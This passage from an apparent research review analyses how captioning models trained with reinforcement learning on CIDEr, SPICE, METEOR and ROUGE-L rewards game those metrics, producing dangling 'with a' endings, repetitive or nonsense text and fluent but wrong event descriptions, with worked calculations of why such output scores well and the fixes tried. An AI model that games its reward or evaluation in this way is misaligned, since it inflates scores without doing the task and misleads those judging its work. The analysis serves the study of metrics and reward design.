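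The 2015 system outscored people without any reinforcement learning. The challenge's human judges rated 27.3% of its captions as good as a person's or better, compared with 63.8% of captions by other people. They also found the human captions more correct and more detailed. The system tied for first place among the machines, so its CIDEr score reflected real ability. But about 60% of its captions appeared word for word in the training data, which fits Chan and colleagues' suspicion that models outscore people by following patterns common to many references.

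SCST widened the gap in CIDEr, but without comparable evidence from human judges. Rennie and colleagues inspected the captions and found that all their systems performed similarly on ordinary COCO images, regardless of training method. The improvements were clearer on photographs of objects in unusual places. For a picture of a boat beside a building, the attention models produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" after cross-entropy training and "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building" after SCST. The simplest model, also trained with SCST, gave the same picture a caption about a statue of a man on a bike.

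Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, later compared human captions with those from systems trained with a CIDEr reward. By then the COCO leaderboard ranked the human captions 250th. Four of the researchers rated captions for 500 images without knowing which came from a person, scoring accuracy and coverage of what mattered in the image separately out of five. The strongest system, VinVL-large, had a CIDEr score of 141.8, while the human captions had 111.5. (These scores use four references and a different test set, so they are not comparable with the leaderboard's.) The raters still preferred the human captions, by 4.56 to 4.25 overall. The human captions led by 4.82 to 4.54 on accuracy and by a wider margin, 4.35 to 3.97, on coverage.

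The comparison somewhat favours people, because Kasai and colleagues replaced the 13% of human captions that would have scored below 4, many of which paid annotators had written carelessly. They wanted to measure how well a person does with reasonable effort, which is different from how good the average COCO caption is.

One of their examples is a photograph of a burst fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow. One machine caption describes a red hydrant "spewing water on a street" and gets a CIDEr score of 139.2. Another describes it "spraying water on a street" and scores 205.2, although the raters gave both the same marks. The human caption, which also mentions the rainbow, got full marks from the raters but a CIDEr score of only 120.5.

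Among the four machine systems in the study, those with higher CIDEr scores also had higher ratings. The lowest-scoring system, an Up-Down model trained only with cross-entropy, had a CIDEr score of 110.7 and a rating of 3.88. Its CIDEr score was almost the same as that of the human captions, but its rating was 0.68 points lower. The other three systems were all trained with a CIDEr reward, but they also used larger language models and more data, so the effect of the reward can't be isolated.

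## Captions that end in "with a": broken grammar from CIDEr rewards (2016–2018)

The success of SCST depended on how the reward treated the end-of-sentence token, a detail that Rennie and colleagues described only in an appendix. Scorers normally drop this token and compare only the words. When Rennie and colleagues trained that way, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gain in score, even though the reward was CIDEr-D, with its length penalty and clipping. They then counted the token as a word in the reward. This sharply lowered the reward for incomplete sentences and, they wrote, "completely resolved" the problem. They published no figures for how common the fragments were before or after the change.

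Within two years another group found them in almost half of its captions.

### How common the fragments were

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two COCO models with SCST and counted the captions that ended in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". The rate was 46.4% for a model that receives the image as a single vector and 43.7% for a model with attention. Neither model produced any such captions after cross-entropy training alone. When they submitted the attention model's captions to the COCO server, the rate was 72.7%, and they do not explain the difference.

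"A tall building with a clock tower with a" got a CIDEr score of 160.1, and "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" got 146.5, both above the attention model's average of 105.7.

Guo and colleagues then cut off the bad endings and scored the captions again.

| Model | Cross-entropy | SCST | SCST, endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image vector | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| Attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

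Removing the endings erased 4.9 of the 10.6 CIDEr points that SCST had added to the attention model's score, and 5.7 of the 12.0 points it had added to the other model's. Almost half of the apparent improvement in each model therefore came from meaningless fragments. The trimmed captions still scored higher than those from cross-entropy training on CIDEr, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, but lower on METEOR (24.1 against 24.8 for the attention model).

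In *Meta Learning for Image Captioning*, Li, Chen and Liu (2019) observed that an Up-Down model trained on CIDEr also often ended its captions with a preposition plus "a". They selected four images for which a broken caption outscored a human one. "A red fire hydrant in the snow with a" scored 2.57 (257 on the usual scale), while a person's "a fire hydrant and sign covered in snow" scored 2.10.

### Why a fragment pays

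A small calculation with the CIDEr-D formula shows where the extra score comes from. Suppose an image has two reference captions, "a man rides a horse with a dog" and "a man with a hat on a horse", and the model has generated "a man on a horse" so far. The caption can end there, end after "with a", or go on to name an object. With the wrong object, it might read "a man on a horse with a bag".

The result depends on the rarity of each n-gram. In this example:

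- "a" occurs in the references of every image and has a rarity of 0.
- Other n-grams made up only of function words, such as "with" and "on a", have a rarity of 1, which corresponds to about 37% of images.
- N-grams that contain a noun, a verb or an adjective have a rarity of 4, or about 2% of images.

Among single words, the fragment adds only "with" to the calculation, since "a" has no weight. "With" occurs in both references, so it counts as a match. It also adds so little to the length of the candidate's vector (from √33 to √34) that the cosine with the first reference goes up slightly:

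$$\frac{32}{\sqrt{33}\,\sqrt{65}} = 0.691 \quad\text{without the fragment,}\qquad \frac{33}{\sqrt{34}\,\sqrt{65}} = 0.702 \quad\text{with it.}$$

The gain is larger for longer word sequences. The first reference contains "horse with a", so the fragment creates new two-, three- and four-word matches, and the average cosine rises from 0.289 to 0.476.

The second reference has no "with" after "horse", so the new sequences "horse with" and "a horse with" match nothing in it. They also lengthen the candidate's vector, and the average cosine falls from 0.392 to 0.367. But the length penalty, a defence against gaming, more than makes up for this loss. Both references have eight words. The five-word caption is three words short and loses 12% of its score, while the seven-word caption is one word short and loses 1%. After the penalty, the similarity to the second reference is 0.346 without the fragment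 and 0.362 with it.

The table gives the full scores for all three options, including the factor of 10, first under ordinary scoring and then with the end token counted as a word.

| Caption | End token not scored | End token scored |
|---|---|---|
| a man on a horse | 3.00 | **3.42** |
| a man on a horse with a | **4.16** | 3.08 |
| a man on a horse with a bag | 3.65 | 3.33 |

Ordinary scoring gives the fragment the higher score. The fragment also outscores the complete caption with the wrong noun, because "bag" adds several heavily weighted n-grams that match nothing in the references. A model that can't reliably predict the next word can therefore get credit for "with a" without risking a wrong noun.

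Li and colleagues explained the endings in much the same way, saying that a model can add a common phrase to a short caption with little penalty, and the phrase may also match part of a reference caption.

Ending a caption with the fragment raises the reward for only some images. If none of the references continue with "with a" after the noun, the unmatched sequences could easily lower the score more than the better length raises it. This may be why only some of a model's captions end in fragments. In *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) tracked the share of broken captions during training without the end token. It rose and then levelled off at around 50%, and they found no simple rule for which captions the model broke off.

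### How the end token changes the sum

Scoring the end token makes every sentence one word longer, so the differences in length stay the same. The token alone occurs in every reference, so its rarity weight is zero. It affects the score through sequences that combine it with the words before it.

"A man on a horse" now also contains the sequence "horse" plus the end token. The second reference ends in the same three words, so the caption gains matches of two, three and four words, counting the end token as a word. The fragment now contains "a" plus the end token, which can't match because no reference ends in "a". This sequence also gets the highest possible rarity, which is the logarithm of the number of training images (113,287 for COCO), or about 12. The squared length of the fragment's two-word vector rises from 66 to 210, and its cosines for two-, three- and four-word sequences fall.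 The complete caption moves from last place to first, and even the caption with the wrong noun now beats the fragment.

But the token does not rule out fragments. If the second reference ended in "on a brown horse", the short caption would match it less well and score 2.27, while the fragment would score 2.63.

To measure the effect, Hu and colleagues trained a Transformer captioning model with cross-entropy from four random starting points. They then continued training each model with two versions of SCST, one that scored the end token and one that ignored it. The table gives the average CIDEr-D scores on the 5,000 COCO test images.

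| SCST version | CIDEr-D | Captions ending in a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| End token scored | 128.9 | none reported |
| End token ignored | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| End token ignored, fragments removed before scoring | 127.3 | 0% |

Ignoring the token raised the score for all four starting points, by 1.6 to 2.8 points on the test images and by up to 4.3 on the validation images. After the fragments were trimmed, the captions scored 1.6 points below those of the model trained with the token. Training without the token seems to have made the rest of the caption slightly worse too, though trimming also shortened the captions.

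Hu and colleagues found that fragments reappeared if the program left out the token either when counting how many images contain each n-gram or when scoring a caption.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the same repair under harder conditions in *Vocabulary-Wide Credit Assignment for Training Image Captioning Models*. Their method estimates how the score would change if each word in a caption were replaced by any other word in the vocabulary. This gives the model much more precise information about which words raise CIDEr-D, and it made the endings much worse. They counted captions ending in "a", "the", "of" or "with" among 5,000 test captions from two models, Up-Down and SGAE.

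| Training | Up-Down: CIDEr-D | Up-Down: bad endings | SGAE: CIDEr-D | SGAE: bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 109.0 | 0 | 116.7 | 0 |
| SCST | 121.9 | 338 | 127.8 | 264 |
| SCST, then word-by-word credit | 126.2 | 1,529 | 130.1 | 1,683 |
| The same, with the end token scored | 125.0 | 9 | 129.1 | 114 |

Including the end-of-sentence token in scoring removed over 90% of the bad endings and lowered each model's score by about one point. Liu and colleagues still called such endings an inherent drawback of maximizing CIDEr-D, which has no term that rewards complete sentences.

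### Limiting the words a model may try

Guo and colleagues kept the reward unchanged but restricted which words the model could choose during reinforcement learning. They collected all three-word or four-word sequences that occurred at least five times in the COCO training captions. The model could pick a word only if it completed one of these sequences together with the words just before it. Since people do not end captions in "with a", the model could not sample a caption that ended that way and so never received a reward for one.

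The restriction reduced the number of words to choose from at each step from more than 9,000 to an average of 56. The researchers also drew ten captions for each image and trained on the best one. Together these changes made training almost twice as fast.

A list of short sequences covers only two or three words of context, so Guo and colleagues also tried a small neural language model, trained on the same captions, that uses all the preceding words. They allowed a word if its probability under the language model was at least a set minimum, which started at 0.00005 for the first word and doubled at every step, reaching about 2.6% by the tenth. The results for the attention model were as follows.

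| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Bad endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCST | 105.7 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 43.7% |
| SCST, endings removed | 100.8 | 30.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Three-word sequences | 100.4 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 0% |
| Four-word sequences | 102.0 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0% |
| Neural language model | 105.9 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 0% |

All three restrictions eliminated the bad endings. On CIDEr, though, the three-word version did slightly worse than trimming the SCST captions, and the four-word version did only 1.2 points better. The neural language model matched the score of the untrimmed SCST captions without producing any fragments. On the COCO server, however, SCST scored 109.3 with its fragments, compared with 104.7 for the four-word version and 104.3 for the neural language model.

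Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to compare captions from the four-word version with SCST captions for 200 images, without knowing which model had written which. The four-word version won 400 of the 1,000 judgments, lost 251 and tied in 349. That margin is smaller than one might expect, given that over 40% of the SCST captions were visibly broken. Judges may have overlooked a stray "with a" when the rest of the caption was more accurate. The test didn't include SCST captions with the broken endings trimmed, so it cannot show whether the restriction improved anything besides the endings.

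The researchers took novelty as a further sign of quality, although a new caption can be wrong. On average over five runs, 77.83% of the four-word version's captions did not occur in the training data, compared with 59.28% for SCST. The SCST figure is surprisingly low, given that a caption ending in "with a" is almost certain to be new. If 43.7% of SCST's captions still ended in such fragments, only about 28% of its complete captions were new.

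Li and colleagues instead changed the reward by adding SPICE to CIDEr, reasoning that SPICE would treat a dangling ending as a relation that matches nothing in the references. SPICE rose from 21.0 to 21.3 and CIDEr fell from 120.9 to 120.4, which they took as a sign of better grammar and content. But a model trained on this combined reward still wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a". Adding a cross-entropy loss to the same reward produced "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a". Their own method takes separate training steps towards the reward and towards the human captions, then combines them. The model trained this way ended the caption with "shower".

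### Why the problem came back after 2016

Guo and colleagues' rates of 44% and 46% came two years after Rennie and colleagues had reported a complete solution in 2016. The simplest explanation is that Guo and colleagues did not score the end token, since their rates are close to the 50% that Hu and colleagues measured without scoring it.

The public code complicates this explanation. Guo and colleagues built their models on Ruotian Luo's self-critical.pytorch, an unofficial implementation of SCST. Hu and colleagues inspected a version of this code and found that it scores the end token. So does the early copy in *Medical Image Caption*, a repository that adapts the code to medical images. Its reward function turns each generated caption and reference into a string of word numbers, up to and including the 0 that stands for the end token.

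The early copy's sampling loop stops as soon as every caption in the batch is finished, before it stores the final 0 for the longest one, so that caption reaches the scorer without an end token. This affects too few captions to explain a rate of 46%.

Guo and colleagues changed how the program samples words, but they do not say whether they also changed the reward function. They never mention scoring the end token, so it is unclear whether their reward included it.

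Hu and colleagues classified 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022, mainly by inspecting the code. Twelve scored the end token, eight did not, and for five they found no code. The eight include M² Transformer (2020) and GRIT (2022). Researchers could easily miss the omission, because about half of the captions from such a system are complete and a paper usually prints only a few examples.

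Omitting the token explains most of the conflict, but probably not all. SGAE is among the twelve systems that score the token, yet when Liu and colleagues started from a pretrained SGAE model, 264 of its 5,000 captions, about 5%, had bad endings after SCST. If that model came from the code that Hu and colleagues inspected, scoring the token made fragments much rarer but did not eliminate them, as in the example with the brown horse. The problem may have been "completely resolved" in the models that Rennie and colleagues trained, but not in every model trained with their fix.

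The omission also distorted comparisons between systems. When Hu and colleagues retrained AoANet, a leading model from 2019, it scored 127.6 with the end token and 131.0 without it. X-Transformer, a leading model from 2020, scored 131.8 with the token. Omitting the token therefore raised AoANet's score by 3.4 points, almost as much as the 4.2-point difference between the two models when both included it. Hu and colleagues did not recommend either version. They released a library, SacreEOS, that generates a short code showing how a system handled the token, and asked researchers to print the code next to their scores.

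## CIDEr rewards for short video clips: right phrases, wrong events (2017–2018)

Readers can tell that a caption ending in "with a" is broken without seeing the picture, but they have to check the video to notice that a fluent caption describes something that didn't happen. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) documented such fluent but wrong captions in one of the first video captioning systems trained with a CIDEr reward. They also changed the reward to reduce the problem and asked people to compare the captions.

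### The video model and the mixed loss

Their model takes three frames from each second of video, processes the sequence forwards and backwards, and can weight the frames differently for each word of the caption. All the published results come from averaging the word probabilities of five copies of the model, each trained from a different random starting point.

Pasunuru and Bansal first trained the model with cross-entropy and then with REINFORCE, using CIDEr-D as the reward and a learned baseline like MIXER's. They expected that training on the reward alone could make captions less readable, or raise the score without improving them, so they kept some cross-entropy training in a mixed loss:

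$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{reward}}.$$

For the CIDEr reward on MSR-VTT, $\gamma$ was 0.9995, so cross-entropy had a weight of 0.0005. If a sampled caption scores 0.25 above the baseline, the update pushes towards its words about 500 times as hard as towards the words of the reference. But much of that larger push is sampling noise that cancels out over many updates, while the cross-entropy term always pushes towards sentences that people wrote. Pasunuru and Bansal found that the mixed loss kept captions more fluent than MIXER's gradual schedule, but they gave no figures for this and no results for training without the cross-entropy term.

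They tested the method on MSR-VTT and on YouTube2Text, another name for MSVD, which has 1,970 clips with about 40 captions each.

### Why a wrong event can score well

Pasunuru and Bansal listed some captions that the model sampled during training. The CIDEr scores below are based on all of a clip's references, although the table shows only one. The last column is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a reference implies the caption.

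| Sampled caption | One of the references | CIDEr | Implied by a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a monkey pulls a woman | a monkey pulls a dogs tail | 116.4 | 0.04 |
| a dog is jumping in cucumbers | the dog is jumping in the snow | 126.2 | 0.03 |
| a man and a whale are swimming in a pool | a man and a woman is swimming in the pool | 192.5 | 0.02 |
| a panda is eating some fried | a panda is eating some bamboo | 256.8 | 0.14 |

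All four scores are well above the averages of the cross-entropy model, which were 44.6 on MSR-VTT and 83.9 on YouTube2Text.

The CIDEr-D formula explains why the wrong noun lowers the score so little. Suppose the monkey clip has only the reference in the table, "a" has a rarity of zero, and all other n-grams are equally rare.

| Sequence length | In the caption | In the reference | Shared | Cosine |
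|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.577 |
| 2 words | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.671 |
| 3 words | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.577 |
| 4 words | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.408 |

The average is 0.558, and the score is 5.51 after the length penalty and the factor of 10. "Woman" is the last word of the caption, so the error affects only four n-grams, one of each length, while a wrong word in the middle of a long caption can affect ten. English usually puts the object after the verb, so the word that identifies the event is often at or near the end, where a mistake lowers the score least.

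A correct caption in different words scores much lower. "A monkey tugs the tail of a dog" shares only "monkey", "tail" and "a monkey" with the reference and scores 1.37, a quarter of the score for the caption about pulling a woman.

Rarity weights sometimes help. Pasunuru and Bansal give the example of "a man is playing football" for a clip of basketball. "Basketball" is probably much rarer than "man", "is" or "playing", so missing it lowers the score more than one wrong word in five would suggest. In the monkey clip the weights probably hurt, because the caption gets heavy credit for "monkey", while a common word like "woman" adds little to the length of its vector.

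If the baseline for the monkey clip were 0.839 (the cross-entropy model's average on YouTube2Text), the caption's score of 1.164 would exceed it by 0.325. Training would then make "woman" more probable along with the correct words.

### The CIDEnt reward

Pasunuru and Bansal's remedy relies on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A monkey pulls a dog's tail" entails "a monkey pulls an animal's tail", but the reverse does not hold, and neither sentence entails "a monkey pulls a woman".

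To test for entailment, they used a classifier trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from the domain of image captions. It gives probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. They put its accuracy on entailment between captions at 92%. The classifier compares a sampled caption with every reference for the clip, and the highest entailment probability becomes the caption's score, Ent. The new reward, CIDEnt, is

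$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases}\text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if Ent} < \beta,\\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\beta$ is 0.33, because with three labels a probability below one third means the classifier gives another label a higher probability. The penalty $\lambda$ is 0.45 for MSR-VTT and 0.75 for YouTube2Text, roughly the cross-entropy model's average CIDEr score on each dataset.

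"A monkey pulls a woman" has an Ent of 0.04, so its reward falls from 1.164 to 0.714 with the MSR-VTT penalty, or to 0.414 with the YouTube2Text penalty. The cross-entropy model's average CIDEnt was 0.344 on MSR-VTT and 0.681 on YouTube2Text, so only the YouTube2Text penalty takes the caption below average. "A panda is eating some fried" stays far above average with either. The penalty therefore does not rule out wrong captions, but it gives them lower rewards than captions that match the references equally well and pass the check.

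The classifier does not take the video as input. If a caption mentions a true detail that no reference contains, the classifier may well label it neutral, which lowers the reward by 0.45 or 0.75. A vague caption such as "a man is doing something" passes easily because many references entail it. Only the CIDEr part of the reward discourages such captions. Some rewards from 2025 and 2026 instead use a language model to check a caption's individual claims.

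### Scores and human judgments

Both rewards raised CIDEr on both datasets.

| Dataset | Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | Cross-entropy | 44.6 | 38.6 | 27.7 | 59.5 | 34.4 |
| MSR-VTT | CIDEr reward | 51.0 | 39.1 | 28.2 | 60.9 | 37.4 |
| MSR-VTT | CIDEnt reward | 51.7 | 40.5 | 28.4 | 61.4 | 44.0 |
| YouTube2Text | Cross-entropy | 83.9 | 52.4 | 35.0 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
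| YouTube2Text | CIDEr reward | 89.4 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 72.2 | 69.4 |
| YouTube2Text | CIDEnt reward | 88.6 | 54.4 | 34.9 | 72.2 | 71.6 |

On MSR-VTT, the CIDEnt reward produced a higher CIDEr score than the CIDEr reward did. The entailment check may not be the only reason, because the CIDEnt model also trained with twice the weight on cross-entropy (0.001 instead of 0.0005).

For the human comparison, judges saw pairs of captions for 250 MSR-VTT test clips without knowing which model had produced which. They chose which caption was more relevant to the video and which was more coherent, meaning logical, fluent and readable, or said they couldn't tell the two apart.

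| Comparison | Question | Earlier model better | Later model better | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, then CIDEr reward | Relevance | 13.6% | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| Cross-entropy, then CIDEr reward | Coherence | 4.0% | 3.2% | 92.8% |
| CIDEr reward, then CIDEnt reward | Relevance | 11.6% | 18.4% | 70.0% |
| CIDEr reward, then CIDEnt reward | Coherence | 2.8% | 2.8% | 94.6% |

CIDEr training made the captions more relevant. On relevance, the judges preferred the CIDEr-trained model for 54 clips and the cross-entropy model for 34. On coherence, they preferred the CIDEr-trained model for 8 clips and the cross-entropy model for 10, so any harm was too small to measure. Broken endings must have been much rarer than in the COCO models that Guo and colleagues tested, where almost half the captions trailed off. The cross-entropy term may have helped, but Pasunuru and Bansal do not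 mention whether they scored the end token.

The size of a CIDEr gain poorly predicted how strongly human judges preferred the new model. Replacing cross-entropy training with the CIDEr reward raised the CIDEr score by 6.4 points, and the CIDEr model won on relevance by 20 clips. Switching from the CIDEr reward to CIDEnt added only 0.7 points, but the CIDEnt model won by 17 clips, 46 to 29. On YouTube2Text, the CIDEnt model scored 0.8 points lower on CIDEr, yet judges preferred it for 34 clips and the CIDEr model for 21.

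The samples are small. Pasunuru and Bansal report a p-value below 0.03 for CIDEnt's lead on MSR-VTT, but a two-sided sign test on its 46 wins and 29 losses gives about 0.06. The same preference on the other dataset strengthens the case for CIDEnt.

The CIDEnt column can also be used to estimate the share of captions that failed the entailment check. Each failure subtracts a fixed penalty from the caption's CIDEr score, so the share is the difference between the average CIDEr and CIDEnt scores divided by the penalty. This assumes that the published scores use the same penalties as training.

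| Training | Failures on MSR-VTT | Failures on YouTube2Text |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23% | 21% |
| CIDEr reward | 30% | 27% |
| CIDEnt reward | 17% | 23% |

By this estimate, CIDEr training increased the share of captions that no reference implied, even though judges found the captions more relevant overall. Both can be true because a caption can fail the check and still be better than one that is entirely wrong. For a clip of a concert, the cross-entropy model wrote "a person is playing a video game". The CIDEr-trained model wrote "a band is playing a video game", which gets the band right but the activity wrong. The CIDEnt model wrote "a band is performing a song".

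### BLEU as a reward

Pasunuru and Bansal also trained a model on MSR-VTT with BLEU as the reward. Its BLEU score rose, but human raters judged its captions worse than those of the cross-entropy model. When they added the entailment penalty to BLEU, both BLEU and the corrected score rose, but raters still judged the captions worse. They report no figures for either result, so it is unknown how much worse the captions were.

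The difference from CIDEr may come from how the two metrics treat common phrases. BLEU gives a match on "a man is" as much credit as a match on three informative words, even if the phrase occurs in only one reference. A model can therefore raise its BLEU score by writing phrases that fit many clips. CIDEr gives such phrases little weight.

Training with a SPICE reward failed differently, producing long, repetitive phrases. *Synchronized Audio-Visual Frames with Fractional Positional Encoding for Transformers in Video-to-Text Translation* (2021) still used BLEU-4, in a weighted sum with CIDEr, as the reward for self-critical training on video clips.

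### Self-critical training on clips

Other groups soon trained clip captioners on CIDEr, mostly with SCST. In *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning*, Phan, Henter and colleagues (2017) found the familiar broken endings, such as "a woman is talking to a". Scoring the end token removed most of them.

*Video Captioning via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared ordinary policy-gradient training with a system that plans a caption phrase by phrase. *Controllable Video Captioning with POS Sequence Guidance Based on Gated Fusion Network* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) applied SCST to a model that first predicts the sentence's grammatical structure. For each paper's model, the table compares MSR-VTT results from cross-entropy training and from ordinary training on a CIDEr reward.

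| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | BLEU-4 before | BLEU-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasunuru and Bansal | 44.6 | 51.0 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | 44.7 | 46.3 | 41.3 | 40.6 |
| Phan and colleagues | 47.3 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 41.3 |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | 48.7 | 53.4 | 42.0 | 41.3 |

In the COCO experiments of Rennie and colleagues, a CIDEr reward also raised BLEU-4. On MSR-VTT, it lowered BLEU-4 in three of the four models. The exception was Pasunuru and Bansal's model, which kept some cross-entropy training but also had the lowest starting BLEU-4 score.

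Phan and colleagues raised both CIDEr and BLEU-4 without sampling any captions. They kept cross-entropy training but multiplied the loss for each human caption by that caption's CIDEr score against the other captions of the same clip, so unusual or mistaken references had less influence. CIDEr rose from 47.3 to 49.7 and BLEU-4 from 43.0 to 44.1. Giving more weight to typical human captions therefore produced about half of SCST's CIDEr gain. Further training of this model with REINFORCE raised CIDEr to 54.2 but lowered BLEU-4 to 41.4.

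When a whole caption gets a single reward, a wrong noun shares in it. The phrase-by-phrase system of Wang, Chen and colleagues addressed this by rewarding each word for the change in CIDEr when the model adds it, plus a discounted sum of the later changes. In the simplified monkey example, "a monkey pulls a" scores 6.54 and adding "woman" lowers this to 5.51, so "woman" gets a reward of −1.03. But the model would then score higher by stopping after "a" than by naming the wrong object, which gives it an incentive to produce broken endings.

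The phrase-by-phrase system reached a CIDEr score of 48.0, compared with 46.3 for ordinary reward training. For a clip of men racing around a track, ordinary reward training produced the caption "a man is playing a football game", while the phrase-by-phrase system produced "a group of people are running on a track".

None of these three papers reports human ratings, and CIDEr is a weak substitute for them when systems score as high as human captions. Phan and colleagues quote figures from *Knowing Yourself* (2017), in which held-out human captions on MSR-VTT average 50.2 and a leading system scores 52.9. That paper still concludes that captioning models have far to go, particularly in generalizing.

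Human ratings exist for the clip captioners in TRECVID, an annual evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2019, crowd workers rated how well each caption described its video on a scale from 0 to 100, and NIST (2019) collected these ratings for one main entry per team. According to *TRECVID 2019* (2020), no system reached the level of the human captions, and the human ratings correlated least with the other scores.

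One of the two top-rated teams had used reinforcement learning. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RUC_AIM3 at TRECVID 2019*, added two rewards to the usual caption metrics, one for fluency as estimated by a language model and one for the similarity between caption and video as estimated by a matching model. For its entries, the team also generated captions with several models and used the same two measures to select the best. In validation tests, this selection raised CIDEr from 21.0 to 23.4, while adding the two rewards had raised it by only 0.3. The high human ratings therefore cannot be credited to the rewards alone.

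## METEOR, ROUGE-L and SPICE as rewards: repeated phrases and nonsense (2016–2018)

SPICE looked promising as a reward because its scores had matched human judgments in the 2015 COCO challenge far better than CIDEr's had. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) trained an image captioning model with SPICE as the reward, and it produced long, repetitive captions. For a photograph of a red and yellow fire engine, the model's caption after cross-entropy training described "a red and white bus". After SPICE training, the caption described a bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" and continued until it reached the 30-word limit.

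Liu and colleagues argued that captions people like should score high on a good metric, and that captions that score high should be ones people like. They thought SPICE met only the first condition. This problem could not show up in the challenge because nobody had trained the competing systems to maximize SPICE.

### Why SPICE tolerates repetition

If a caption contains $c$ facts, the pool of facts from the references contains $r$, and $m$ of them match, the SPICE score simplifies to $2m/(c+r)$. Adding one more fact, with a probability $q$ of being in the pool, raises the expected score if

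$$\frac{2(m+q)}{c+r+1} > \frac{2m}{c+r}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad q > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{\text{SPICE}}{2}.$$

Captioning models of the time had SPICE scores of about 0.2, so adding a guessed fact to a caption raised its score on average if the guess had more than a 10% chance of being right. For example, a caption with three correct facts out of five, scored against 20 facts from the reference captions, gets 6/25, or 0.24. If the model adds five more facts and only one is correct, the score rises to 8/30, or 0.27.

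SPICE does not penalize a caption for repeating a noun. Anderson and colleagues designed it not to list several objects of the same kind separately, so a second "street" adds no new fact. The words between the repeated nouns can still add new relations, such as a bus in front of a bus, and each new relation is another chance to match the facts pooled from the reference captions.

### SPIDEr

Liu and colleagues' remedy was SPIDEr, which weights SPICE and CIDEr equally. The CIDEr half discourages rambling because CIDEr-D's length penalty leaves a 30-word caption with only 0.4% of its score against a ten-word reference. CIDEr also dominates the sum, since typical scores were about 1.0 for CIDEr and 0.2 for SPICE. The model trained on SPIDEr correctly described the photograph as "a red fire truck is on a city street".

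The table gives scores from the COCO server. The combined reward is a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE-L.

| Trained on | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.7 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 96.6 | 24.9 | 55.0 | 34.6 |
| CIDEr | 99.5 | 24.9 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Combined reward | 101.3 | 25.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| SPIDEr | 100.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 32.2 |

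Raters then judged captions for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, with three raters per caption. They rated 38% of the cross-entropy model's captions better than bad, compared with 87% of a sample of human captions. Both reward-trained models did significantly better than the cross-entropy model. The SPIDEr model beat the combined-reward model by 4 percentage points, even though it had scored lower on all four metrics in the table.

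Liu and colleagues left the SPICE-only model out of this test because its captions were plainly bad. They also left out the CIDEr-only model, so the ratings don't show how much adding SPICE to the CIDEr reward improved the captions.

### Nonsense stories

Models trained with METEOR or ROUGE-L as the reward produced worse text than those trained with SPICE when the references had little in common. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained models to tell a story about five photographs, with roughly one sentence per photograph. Their dataset, VIST, has 10,117 Flickr albums, and the scorer compares each generated story with five human-written stories. People add feelings and events that the photographs don't show, so their stories about the same album can differ completely.

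The researchers first trained a model with cross-entropy, using scheduled sampling, and then continued with each of four metrics as the reward.

| Trained on | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | **40.2** | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | **33.8** | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
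| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

The METEOR-trained model had the highest METEOR score by far, but it wrote passages such as "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." The ROUGE-L model repeated the string "we the was a . and to the ." four times.

METEOR's formula explains much of the first result. If a story has $c$ words, the reference has $r$, and $m$ of them match, the weighted mean of precision and recall simplifies to

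$$F = \frac{m}{\alpha r + (1-\alpha)c}.$$

If word order is ignored, an extra word raises $F$ when its chance of matching is greater than $(1-\alpha)F$. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) sets $\alpha$ to 0.85 for English, so when $F$ is 0.6, a word needs only a 9% chance of matching. Few names, objects or events in a story are that predictable, but "the", "to" and "were" are almost certain to match. Each word of the reference can match only once, but a story of several sentences usually contains "the" several times, so several copies of it can match.

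The 2014 version of METEOR gives a function word such as "the" a third of the weight of a content word. This reduces the gain from each function word, but the 9% threshold stays the same because the lower weight applies to both the penalty for a miss and the credit for a match.

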